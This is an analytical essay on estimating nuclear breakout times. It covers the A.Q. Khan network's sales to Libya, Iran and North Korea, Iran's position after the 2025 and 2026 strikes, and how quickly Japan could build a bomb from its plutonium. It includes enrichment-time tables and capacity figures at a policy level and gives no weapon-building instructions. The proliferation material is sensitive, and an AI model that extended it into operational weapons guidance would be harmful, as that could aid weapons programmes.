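Libya bought more from the network than any other customer but achieved the least with it. According to the IAEA's 2008 report on the country, Khan first offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because it did not have the people or the industry to use it. Libya made a deal with him between 1989 and 1991 and received drawings and some parts, but a UN embargo in 1992 helped to stop the rest. Libya at first told inspectors nothing about these contacts. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that they began about a decade earlier than Libya had admitted. Libya's first account implied that it had been buying for eight years when it gave up,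 rather than nearly thirteen.

Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200, but it didn't run a single one successfully until October 2000. It then began to install three cascades, the largest with 64 machines. None was complete by April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

Libya had meanwhile ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model. Large deliveries began in December 2002, but they contained no rotating parts, so Libya could not build one complete machine from them. By Braun and Chyba's figures, each centrifuge of this type can do about 5 SWU a year. An analyst who counted the order as capacity would have credited Libya with 50,000 SWU a year and a breakout time of about five weeks, although Libya had never enriched any uranium.

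Libya also had little uranium in a form it could enrich. It owned 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate but could not turn it into uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. The network supplied about 2 tonnes of the gas. If this was natural uranium, it contained less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, under half the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. Libya also received documents on weapon design and manufacture in late 2001 or early 2002. Libya said it never worked on them, and the IAEA concluded that the country could not have designed or made weapon components.

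A lack of money did not hold Libya back. Braun and Chyba report that its purchases brought the network an estimated $100 million. Hymans (2012) makes the same point more broadly in *Botching the Bomb*, noting that Libya and Iraq spent vast amounts over decades, while China built its bomb during a period of famine.

Fitzpatrick told Congress that Libya could possibly have had a bomb by 2007 if it had kept going. This seems too fast, since Libya had needed more than three years to get one ready-made centrifuge working. In under four years it would have had to obtain the missing parts, run thousands of centrifuges, secure far more uranium and find people able to build a weapon.

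Iran started earlier and bought less. It met members of the network in 1986 and 1987, according to an IAEA report. Iran said the network delivered only drawings and some parts of one or two centrifuges (IAEA 2005). In 1994 and 1995 Iran bought two containers of surplus Pakistani equipment for $3 million. Braun and Chyba cite a report that these and other parts allowed it to assemble 500 working centrifuges by 1995.

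If that figure is right, Iran made little use of them for years. It began testing a cascade of ten machines at Natanz only in August 2003, 16 years after the first purchase and before it suspended much of its nuclear work. Montgomery blames incomplete plans, used and broken parts, and how slowly Iran learned to make its own. Iran realised that the design was poor but didn't test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

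North Korea made better use of what it bought. Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending it centrifuge drawings and parts in 1998, as part of an exchange for ballistic missiles. North Korea chose the better of Pakistan's two main models and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, according to Montgomery.

None of this supplied the material for North Korea's first bomb. The country had been separating plutonium since 1989, and it used plutonium in its first test, in October 2006. Montgomery therefore concludes that the network did not materially speed up that test. Fitzpatrick disagrees, arguing that the enrichment deal led to the test by bringing down the 1994 Agreed Framework, which had frozen the plutonium programme. The dates are consistent with his argument, since in October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium, and North Korea restarted its reactor the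 following March. Buying centrifuges may therefore have brought the bomb forward, though North Korea might have left the agreement for other reasons.

### Did buying save time?

Braun and Chyba expected more networks like Khan's. States seeking a bomb had depended on suppliers in industrial countries, whose sales export controls could restrict. Now developing countries were trading with each other and could fill gaps in each other's programmes, as Pakistan could with its centrifuges and North Korea with its missiles. Braun and Chyba called such groups "proliferation rings". They thought these would make weapons cheaper and quicker to get, leave other governments less time to react and, unless stopped, eventually make export controls "moot".

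North Korea was Braun and Chyba's main example of faster enrichment. The CIA estimated that it had started its centrifuge programme in 2000 and could be producing highly enriched uranium at full scale by the middle of the decade, in about half the time other developing countries had needed. But outsiders first saw a plant in 2010, ten years after the CIA's starting date, which is close to the time Pakistan took. Braun and Chyba's forecast could still be right if North Korea had an earlier plant that nobody has identified.

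The prediction about export controls has held up less well. Khan's network never became independent of industrial suppliers. The IAEA names 13 countries, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, whose companies or other entities made or shipped goods for Libya. Governments also stopped important shipments, including parts for about 4,000 North Korean centrifuges. Those parts had got as far as Egypt. Braun and Chyba acknowledged that the network might be a one-off. Fitzpatrick reported in 2007 that the sellers who came after Khan mostly offered selected items and were far less integrated, although Iran's own purchasing operation had grown at least as large as Khan's.

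In *Ringing in Proliferation*, Montgomery (2005) replied that Iran, Libya and North Korea had been unable to cut their development times significantly. He attributed this largely to a lack of tacit knowledge, which the CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* describes as knowledge gained from actually building a bomb. Centrifuges also require tacit knowledge. A drawing shows what a part should look like, but engineers also need to know why its designers made it that way and what to do when it fails. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had abandoned the design before he took it.

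Weak organisation made matters worse. In Pakistan, the uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Libya may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip, which would help explain its lack of urgency. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how they needed.

In his more recent essay, Montgomery goes further and argues that the sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He relies partly on an estimate by Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, that Pakistan took six years to complete its version of the Urenco design, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves averaged two. On these figures, a buyer could lose four years by choosing the complicated machine.

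This is plausible for Pakistan, which had been planning a simpler centrifuge before it switched to Khan's. It is less convincing for Libya, which tried from the early 1980s to 1992 to develop its own centrifuge with a foreign expert and never got one to work. Libya got further with the machines it bought, but not far enough to enrich uranium.

The network's effect on Iran is harder to judge. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably never have enriched uranium with centrifuges without the network, but Kemp's history of twenty countries suggests it could have. Iran took longer than the 14-year average that Sagan cites for successful centrifuge programmes, but that average leaves out the 11 countries in the same study that never produced material. Iran's purchases may have done more to prevent failure than to save time. Fitzpatrick's finding that they let Iran skip many steps is consistent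 with this, because a programme can skip early steps and still get stuck on later ones.

Buying also carried a risk of exposure. The customers used similar parts, so what intelligence agencies learned about one helped them recognise another's purchases. According to Montgomery, knowledge of the equipment also helped to sabotage Iran's enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. But Iran's first purchase stayed out of public view for about 15 years, so an estimator can't assume that other governments will notice a deal in time.

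### Counting a purchase in an estimate

The time a purchase saves on a particular step is:

time saved = time to develop the item − time to get the bought version working

Buying technology can slow a nuclear weapons programme, as Kemp's figures suggest it did for Pakistan. Even when a purchase speeds up one step, the country gets a bomb sooner only if that step was holding up the rest of the programme. Khan's weapon documents saved Libya no time, for instance, because it had no enriched uranium and nobody able to use the documents.

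| Purchase | What it can shorten | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings | designing a machine | making accurate parts and learning to run the machine |
| Assembled centrifuges | building the first machines for testing | connecting them in cascades, keeping them running and making replacements |
| Parts in bulk | expanding a plant that already works | anything missing from the delivery, plus assembly and testing |
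| Uranium hexafluoride | converting ore, until the supply runs out | a conversion plant of the state's own |
| Weapon documents | part of the design work | skilled staff, workshops and testing |

The safest rule is to count only equipment that the state has received in full and knows how to run. Orders and partial deliveries are useful evidence of what it wants, but they should not count toward estimates of its enrichment capacity.

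The same delivery can help an experienced buyer much more than an inexperienced one. By 2025 Iran was installing around 1,000 centrifuges a month, so a shipment of parts for a model it already used could have increased its capacity within weeks. For a state that has never run a cascade, the record supports raising the estimated chance that it will eventually succeed, but shortening the estimated time only slightly or not at all. North Korea is the main reason to allow for some shortening, because it had already run a secret nuclear programme and quickly learned to make the parts itself.

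Estimators should also assume that a determined state can get drawings. The IAEA found that much of the network's information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, which makes it easy to copy. Closing the network did not remove copies already made. Having drawings still saves only a modest amount of time, because most of the delay in Libya and Iran came after the drawings arrived.

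Fissile material is the big exception, because a state that buys enough of it can skip enrichment. Braun and Chyba cite reports that China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons and a complete weapon design, although one US official called the uranium transfer unconfirmed. Such a delivery would cut breakout time to zero, and the time to a weapon would then depend only on how long it took to build the device.

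## Estimating Iran's position since the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Until June 2025, analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because inspectors regularly measured its enriched uranium and counted the centrifuges at its declared plants. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Every estimate since then combines measurements from before the bombing with assumptions about what survived it.

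### The last inventory

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the attack began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency calculated the other 8 from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, so one bomb would take about 42 kilograms of the stock.

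Iran also had 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent and 6,024.4 kilograms enriched to up to 5 percent. By Samore's figures, the 20 percent material was enough for one more bomb and the 5 percent material for nearly nine, though both would need much more enrichment.

The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. By December 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for nearly 18 months. The agency wrote in its February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. In June it could give no information on the stock's current size, composition or location.

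Letting inspectors back in would not fully resolve the uncertainty about Iran's uranium. If they dug out the storage sites and found 400 of the 441 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium, they might be unable to tell whether the other 41 kilograms, almost enough for a bomb, had leaked out during the bombing or been taken away by lorry.

### What the attacks damaged

The IAEA judges that the June 2025 attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. Three were enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The other four were plants at Isfahan that convert uranium or make fuel. The attacks also hit an unfinished reactor at Khondab.

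The United States dropped 12 bunker-buster bombs on Fordow, and its intelligence agencies concluded that the plant was severely damaged and might no longer work, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The strikes also destroyed Iran's above-ground centrifuge factories, and by August 2026 there were no clear signs that Iran was rebuilding them.

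The war that began on 28 February 2026 did less damage to Iran's nuclear programme than the 2025 strikes. The IAEA saw from satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main Natanz enrichment plant had been hit, and that a plant making heavy water, which some reactors need, was badly damaged. Israel also struck a uranium-processing facility in late March. American attacks concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

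After the 2025 strikes, Iran let inspectors into its undamaged sites, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of them except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Since the 2026 war began, they have inspected only the Bushehr power reactor. In September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, but *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls action there unlikely because Russia and China, which both have a veto, opposed the move.

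Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). A deputy foreign minister then said that the damaged sites would stay closed until the war had permanently ended.

### Nine months to a year

After the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the time Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon from 3–6 months to 9–12 months. In May 2026, after two months of the new war, sources told the Miami Herald that the estimate had not changed.

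This is an estimate of the time to a weapon, although some press reports treat it as the time to produce fissile material. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026), for example, summarised the Reuters story but wrote that before the strikes Iran could have produced "enough fissile material for a weapon" in three to six months. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate for that step was less than a week. The strikes roughly doubled or tripled the estimated time to a weapon, but a reader who compared the new figure of up to a year with the estimate of less than a week for fissile material would think they had slowed Iran about fiftyfold.

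The sources did not explain why Iran would need the extra months. It might have to dig out its uranium, install centrifuges somewhere new, replace the conversion plants at Isfahan, or do some of these at the same time. The sources said that several agencies had studied the question separately and broadly agreed, though some assessments differ.

The estimate also counts from Iran's decision to build a bomb, which outsiders might not detect. If Iran had made that decision when the war began in February 2026, most of the estimated year would have passed by December.

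### Why bombing the plants changed so little

According to Iran Watch's figures, Iran had already done about 97 percent of the work needed to enrich its 60 percent uranium to weapons grade, so finishing takes very few centrifuges. If the strikes had destroyed 99 percent of the enrichment capacity Iran had installed by February 2025, the remaining 1 percent could still have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about ten weeks.

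Destroying most of the stock might not add much to the estimate either, because a tenth of it is enough for a first bomb. To add years, an attacker would have to destroy, remove or permanently bury nearly all of it. Eric Brewer, who formerly led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, told Reuters that the material is probably in deep underground sites that American bombs can't reach. US officials have considered sending ground troops to retrieve it.

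The table shows how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, depending on which uranium it can reach and how many advanced centrifuges it can run. The estimates are for a plant that is already running, and they use Iran Watch's figures for the work required and an output of 5 SWU a year for each centrifuge.

| Uranium Iran can use | With 1,000 centrifuges | With 100 centrifuges |
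|---|---|---|
| Enriched to 60 percent | 8 days | 12 weeks |
| Enriched to 5 percent | 3 months | almost 2½ years |
| Natural | 9 months | nearly 8 years |

These two unknowns alone can change breakout time from about a week to nearly eight years. Setting up a plant would add time to every figure in the table.

The time to a weapon also depends on how long the device takes to build. Suppose that Iran needs six months for the device work, does it while enriching, and then needs one month for the final steps. If it can reach its 60 percent uranium, it will have a bomb after seven months with either 1,000 centrifuges or 100, because either number can enrich the uranium before the device is ready. If the loss of scientists has stretched the device work to two years, the total rises to 25 months. If Iran has only natural uranium and 100 centrifuges, enrichment takes so long that the loss of scientists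 hardly changes the total.

The strikes probably delayed a small arsenal much more than a single weapon, which the estimate for a first bomb does not show. In May 2025, the Fordow plant could have produced enough material for seven bombs in a little over three weeks. With 100 centrifuges, producing the same amount would take more than a year and a half.

### Can Iran reach its uranium?

The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but has been unable to confirm this. Ynet reports a more detailed estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security, which puts 265 to 287 kilograms buried at Isfahan, perhaps as much as 80 at Fordow, and the rest at Natanz. Natanz would then have at least 74 kilograms, so Iran might need to reach only one of the three sites to have enough for a bomb.

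The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not take heavy equipment. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranian personnel can still get to the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. Satellite images available by August showed no sign that Iran had tried to retrieve the material. The site is under constant surveillance, so Iran might be able to reach the cylinders but not to remove them unnoticed.

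### Which centrifuges survived?

Even before the strikes, inspectors could not rule out a hidden reserve of more than a thousand centrifuges.

In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had gathered centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz, and that Israel had tracked the move, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Some US officials thought Iran was trying to keep equipment out of reach of American strikes. Iran had announced in 2020 that it was building a centrifuge factory at Pickaxe Mountain.

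Experts quoted in August believed that the complex was not yet operating. Satellite images then showed more construction in 2026 than at any earlier time (Bermudez, 2026, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*). Bar Shalom (2026) wrote on 3 December in *איראן ממשיכה להתחפר*, a commentary in the Israeli outlet Zman Yisrael, that the centrifuges there were ready to run. If he is right, Iran has already done the installation work that probably accounts for part of the US estimate. But centrifuges in storage would look the same in satellite images as centrifuges in working cascades.

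### Plants and tunnels nobody has inspected

Iran might also be able to use the Isfahan enrichment plant, which the IAEA has never located. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to" military attack, but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters that they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnel network. Much of the 60 percent enriched uranium may be in the same area. If the plant survived and has working centrifuges, Iran could enrich the uranium there without moving it in view of satellites. If the plant was still an empty hall in June 2025, it would only save Iran some of the excavation needed for a new site.

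Satellite images can leave the purpose of an underground site uncertain. In *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, Lair (2026) describes tunnels that Iran began digging north of Isfahan in January 2026. He thinks they are for a missile base, judging from the early construction and the shape of the mountain, but wants to see permanent surface buildings before being more confident.

The Institute for Science and International Security described what seems to be the same site a week later. It stressed the unusual speed of construction and the location, halfway between the Isfahan nuclear site and Pickaxe Mountain, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi inşa*. Lair's reading is better supported, since a location between two nuclear sites is weak evidence of a building's purpose. An estimator shouldn't add enrichment capacity for this site without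 better evidence.

### Scientists and air defences

Israel has killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that the killings make it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that works as intended. The difficulties that Libya and Iran had with Khan's designs support his view that experience matters. But nobody has published an estimate of how many experienced people remain, so the killings are a better reason to widen the range of estimates for how long the device work would take than to add a particular number of months.

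Iran may also be repairing places where it could do this work. Crissy (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, reports that researchers using satellite images found extensive repairs and stronger defences at Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex with past links to nuclear weapons research. The images can't show what Iran intends to do inside.

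Some US officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, argue that the loss of Iran's air defences has also reduced the threat, because Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites if it rushed for a bomb. The loss lowers the chance that Iran could finish a bomb, provided that other governments notice in time and can hit the right place, but it doesn't change how long the work takes. It also makes less difference at a site as deep as Pickaxe Mountain.

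### How the assessments compare

| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, May 2026 | time to a weapon | 9 months to a year | not published |
| Acton, August 2026 | time to a weapon | less than a year, possibly "substantially less" | enough of Iran's infrastructure survived, and Iran faces no additional pressure |
| Arms Control Association, August 2026 | material for one bomb | weeks | Iran can reach its stock and has about 100 advanced centrifuges |

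The two independent estimates, both reported by Ynet, are compatible with the American one. The Arms Control Association's estimate of "weeks" covers only the material and assumes the two things that are hardest to check. The calculation above gives 12 weeks for the same case, at the slow end of that estimate. Acton's "less than a year" overlaps with the US range, but he allows for a faster result. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations declined to give a figure for rebuilding the programme, though she thinks the capability is "largely still there".

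Israeli officials argued before the June 2025 attack that Iran had already advanced towards a weapon. Israel also contends that Iran secretly preserved key parts of its warhead programme after 2003, whereas US agencies and the IAEA say Iran stopped that work. If Israel is right, Iran has less work left on the weapon itself, so destroying enrichment plants delays it by less. The leaked Israeli estimate of about two years does not help test this view, because it dates from June 2020, before Iran had any uranium enriched to 60 percent.

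As of December 2026, nine months to a year is still a reasonable central estimate of the time Iran would need to build a crude weapon, but the range around it should be wide. Iran might need only a few months if it has a working hidden plant and has already done most of the device work, or several years if it can't recover its enriched uranium and has few centrifuges left. Several years seems less likely, since Iran would have to have lost access to all three storage sites.

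### What is known about intent

*Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, November 2026) reported that there was no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a bomb. Iranian officials have said that the country stopped enriching because its plants were damaged, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Satellite images are consistent with this, but a hundred centrifuges underground could easily escape notice. Iran could be refusing to admit inspectors to hide work on a bomb, to conceal the location of its uranium in case of another attack, or to keep access as something to trade in negotiations.

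In July *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence believed Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted nuclear weapons and did not share his father's hesitation. US officials cautioned that much of the evidence about his views came from before the war. Khamenei was wounded on the first day of the war and had not appeared in public since. Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, but Khamenei said he disagreed with the agreement "as a matter of principle". In November a former adviser to the supreme leader said that Iran might enrich to 90 percent for nuclear propulsion, but this was not an official decision.

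The same intelligence suggests that Khamenei sees less value in a crude bomb than in a warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile. If so, the estimate of nine months to a year may not apply, because a missile warhead would probably have taken Iran one to two years even before the strikes. He might still accept a crude device first if he expected another attack.

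## Estimating how fast Japan could build a bomb

Japan poses the opposite problem from Iran. Inspectors know almost to the kilogram how much plutonium it has, and the part of the stock kept in Japan would be enough for more than a thousand bombs. Yet estimates of how quickly Japan could build one range from a few days to five years, because they rest on different assumptions about whether that plutonium could be used in a weapon and how good the weapon has to be.

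### Japan's plutonium

Japan separated its plutonium from used reactor fuel, or paid British and French plants to do so, in order to use it again in power stations. The recycled fuel is called MOX, a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides. Japan's Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) gives these figures for separated plutonium at the end of 2025:

| Where it is | Tonnes | Form |
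|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.9 | about 7 tonnes of MOX powder and material in processing; most of the rest is finished fuel |
| United Kingdom | 21.7 | awaiting manufacture into MOX fuel |
| France | 12.8 | awaiting manufacture into MOX fuel |
| Total | 44.4 | |

The total did not change in 2025 because Japan separated no plutonium and used none in its reactors. The amount inside the country rose from 8.6 tonnes when France sent back about 1.3 tonnes as fuel for the Takahama power station. Another 201 tonnes remain in used fuel, which Japan would have to reprocess to extract the plutonium.

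The Defense Post's *China Flags Japan's Potential to Develop Nuclear Weapons* repeats a common claim that Japan's 44.4 tonnes of plutonium could make about 5,500 warheads. That figure is the total divided by the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms per bomb, and it doesn't indicate when the first bomb would be ready. With only a hundredth of the plutonium now on its territory, Japan would still have enough for 12 bombs, and the first would take just as long to build.

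More than three-quarters of the stock is also in Europe, and Japan could not get it without British or French cooperation. Most of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium, so Japan would have to separate the two before making metal parts. The IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks applies to such mixtures and to pure plutonium compounds, but a state doing this for the first time would need longer.

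### The Rokkasho plant

Japan Nuclear Fuel, a private company, is building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan. It has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The governor of the prefecture says the company will certainly miss it, while the government says the date stands. In June 2026 the company expected to need another three to four months to prepare a revised design application, according to the plant's progress report. An update in late July said this work was still under way.

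The Rokkasho plant won't separate any plutonium before April 2027, even if the company finishes it on time, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026). Under the operating plan summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would produce its first 0.6 tonnes in the six months to March 2028 and 3.2 tonnes a year by the financial year 2030, enough for 400 bombs a year. This would hardly affect the time to a first bomb, since Japan already has far more plutonium than it would need for one.

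Japan currently has no operational reprocessing plant. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* lists the Rokkasho plant as under construction and an older plant at Tokai as being decommissioned. However, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026) includes an "operational reprocessing plant" among the reasons why Japan is "only inches away" from the nuclear threshold.

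### Can plutonium from power reactors make a bomb?

Breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade material, and most of Japan's plutonium is not weapons-grade. Fuel stays in a power reactor for years, and the longer it stays, the more of its plutonium turns into isotopes that weapon makers don't want. Weapons-grade plutonium is usually at least 93 percent plutonium-239. The two isotopes that the Cabinet Office counts as fissile, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, together make up only 67 percent of Japan's domestic stock.

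The US government holds that such "reactor-grade" plutonium can be used in a nuclear explosive. The Department of Energy has said that the United States successfully tested a device containing it underground in 1962. The IAEA applies its 8-kilogram benchmark to practically all plutonium, whatever the grade. On this view, the unwanted isotopes make the material harder to handle and the size of the explosion harder to predict, but they don't prevent a bomb from working.

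Sceptics reply that a government wanting a dependable weapon would not start with reactor-grade plutonium, which is hard to work with, and that every known plutonium arsenal relies on plutonium made for weapons. They also question the 1962 test, because the plutonium used may have been better suited to weapons than Japan's. The US government has not published that plutonium's exact composition, and it later narrowed its definition of reactor-grade.

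The two sides of the dispute over reactor-grade plutonium are partly answering different questions. The first is right that inspectors must treat Japan's plutonium as usable, because it could make at least a crude bomb. The second has a good case that Japan's armed forces would want better material for a missile warhead. Japan's breakout time is effectively zero if reactor-grade plutonium is good enough, but it could be years if Japan has to make new material.

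Making new plutonium would require a suitable reactor as well as a reprocessing plant. One candidate is Joyo, an experimental reactor north-east of Tokyo. The operator has postponed its restart a second time and won't announce a new date before the end of 2026, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*.

Two Chinese institutes claimed in January 2026 that Japan might already have weapons-grade plutonium from the Joyo reactor. EurAsian Times' *Japan Secretly Building Nukes, Could Go Nuclear Overnight Under Takaichi's Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the institutes relied on a 1994 Greenpeace study, which estimated that Joyo had produced about 40 kilograms before a change to its core. This would be enough for five bombs. But plutonium made in a reactor must be separated before it can be used in a bomb, and an estimate of what Joyo produced is not evidence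 of a secret stock. The IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use.

### Where "six months" comes from

The best-known estimate for Japan has no identifiable source. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, described his search for one in *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). The oldest example he found was a 1986 article in *The Guardian*, which quoted an unnamed "local expert".

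A more exact version, 183 days, was no better sourced. Several writers attributed it to a Japanese official quoted in a Japanese magazine in 1995, but they named different magazines and none gave a full citation. In 2005, *Forbes* attributed the number to a defence official as if the remark were recent. The nearest thing to evidence was a 1994 *Sunday Times* story about a secret British report. It claimed that Japan had all the parts of a bomb except possibly the plutonium core, but it didn't mention six months. Lewis concluded that experts use the number loosely to mean "soon".

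The six-month estimate usually refers to the time Japan would need to build a single device, without a means of delivering it. The estimate makes sense only if Japan uses plutonium it already has and has done most of the work on the device before deciding to build a bomb. These assumptions are inferred, because nobody has published a calculation behind the estimate.

Shorter estimates are even vaguer. In *Japan a "long weekend" from the Bomb* (2007), Acton mocked a speaker who said unnamed experts had told him that Japan could build a bomb "over a long weekend". Joe Biden, then US vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". These remarks would make some sense if they referred only to the fissile material.

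The figure has also shifted between two measures, the time to obtain the material for a bomb and the time to build the bomb. Albessard (2022), in *Japan's nuclear latency*, uses "breakout time" to mean only the time to obtain the material, yet reports that experts have often put Japan's at six months to a year. Japan has had tonnes of separated plutonium for decades, so this figure fits the time to a weapon much better. IntelliNews' *Asia's nuclear arms race stops being hypothetical* still puts the gap between the plutonium and a bomb at "a few months", and Levite and Dalton similarly judge that Japan could probably build a bomb within months.

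### Three to five years

In December 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal government document dated 20 September about whether Japan could develop nuclear weapons by itself. Experts from several government organisations had concluded that a prototype would take at least three to five years, several hundred engineers and roughly $1.7 to $2.5 billion. The government denied that the study existed, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006).

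This estimate also covers the time to build a weapon, but a much more ambitious one. The study assumed that Japan would build new facilities to produce better material than the plutonium from its power reactors, and that it would aim for a warhead small enough for a missile. Lewis thought this was natural, since officials who might have to justify spending billions would want to do the job properly. A 1967 US intelligence estimate had also given three to five years for a Japanese missile warhead, at a cost of $500 to $600 million.

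In an *Arms Control Wonk* post, Jane Vaynman questioned the *Sankei* report. She argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had each taken about four years from scratch, while Japan already had plenty of fissile material and an advanced nuclear industry. South Africa stepped up its work on a bomb design in 1974 and was ready to test a device, without its uranium, in 1977. Vaynman also doubted that money or staff would hold Japan back, since the Rokkasho plant had cost about $20 billion and employed 5,000 people.

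Her comparisons are a good argument against assuming that a first crude device would take five years, but they are less relevant to a missile warhead. The South African example covers only the design of a device. The agreement between the 1967 and 2006 estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Japan's industry changed enormously between those years, so the matching results suggest that both estimates depended mainly on the type of weapon assumed.

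### The Chinese estimate of under three years

*More Nukes In Asia?* (Qasid, December 2025) reported that Chinese experts thought Japan could develop nuclear weapons in less than three years. One of them, a nuclear scientist, cited Japan's industrial capacity and its stock of nuclear fuel. The estimate assumes that Japan has the political will and uses the material it already holds. It is unclear whether the estimate is for one device or several deliverable weapons, so it could refer to any of the clocks that end with a weapon.

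The article compares this with former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger's 2023 remark that Japan was heading towards becoming a nuclear power in five years. Kissinger was predicting what Japan would choose to do, not how long the work would take.

The estimate of "under three years" is more cautious than the six months many Western experts have repeated, even though China has an obvious interest in making Japan look dangerous. It is also close to an American estimate. In Defense Priorities' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at a US think tank, said that Japan could build a device small enough for a missile within a couple of years.

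| Estimate | What Japan would have at the end | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (1986 or earlier) | one device | existing plutonium, with most device work already done |
| Three to five years (*Sankei*, 2006) | a prototype missile warhead | new facilities and purpose-made material |
| A couple of years (Kavanagh, 2025) | a device small enough for a missile | not stated |
| Under three years (Chinese experts, 2025) | "nuclear weapons", type not stated | existing material and the political will |

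### Designers, tests and missiles

A short estimate has to assume that Japan already knows how to build a bomb. In *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Albessard (2026) writes that Japan has not fully mastered several necessary technologies, including metallurgy, detonation and warhead miniaturization. Japan's nuclear engineers have spent their careers on power reactors. They could learn weapon work faster than Libya's could have, but the history of Khan's customers is a reason not to assume that general skill can replace experience with weapons.

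Japan also has no nuclear test site. It could skip a full test, as Iran might, and accept the risk that its first weapon would fail. That risk would be greater with reactor-grade plutonium, because the size of the explosion is harder to predict.

Delivering a bomb has become somewhat easier for Japan. In March 2026 it deployed its first upgraded Type 12 missiles, which should have a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, and finished modifying a destroyer to fire American Tomahawk cruise missiles. Both missiles are conventional, so Japan would have to design a nuclear warhead to fit them. It would also have to modify its F-35A fighters to carry nuclear bombs, as some Japanese advocates of hosting American bombs want it to do.

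### Inspectors, law and the US alliance

Inspectors track Japan's plutonium closely. The Cabinet Office's accounts for 2025 even list 3.2 kilograms that were on the reprocessing plants' books but not in the measured stock, less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Such differences can come from measurement errors or from material sticking to equipment. If Japan took enough for a bomb from its declared stores, inspectors would probably notice within weeks. Other governments would then have months to react if the device was not ready.

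Albessard considers it inconceivable that China, North Korea or Russia would fail to notice a Japanese weapons programme or fail to retaliate. Japan would therefore be less safe while it was building the bomb. A longer programme would make this worse, which gives Japan a reason to build a crude device first, or not to start at all.

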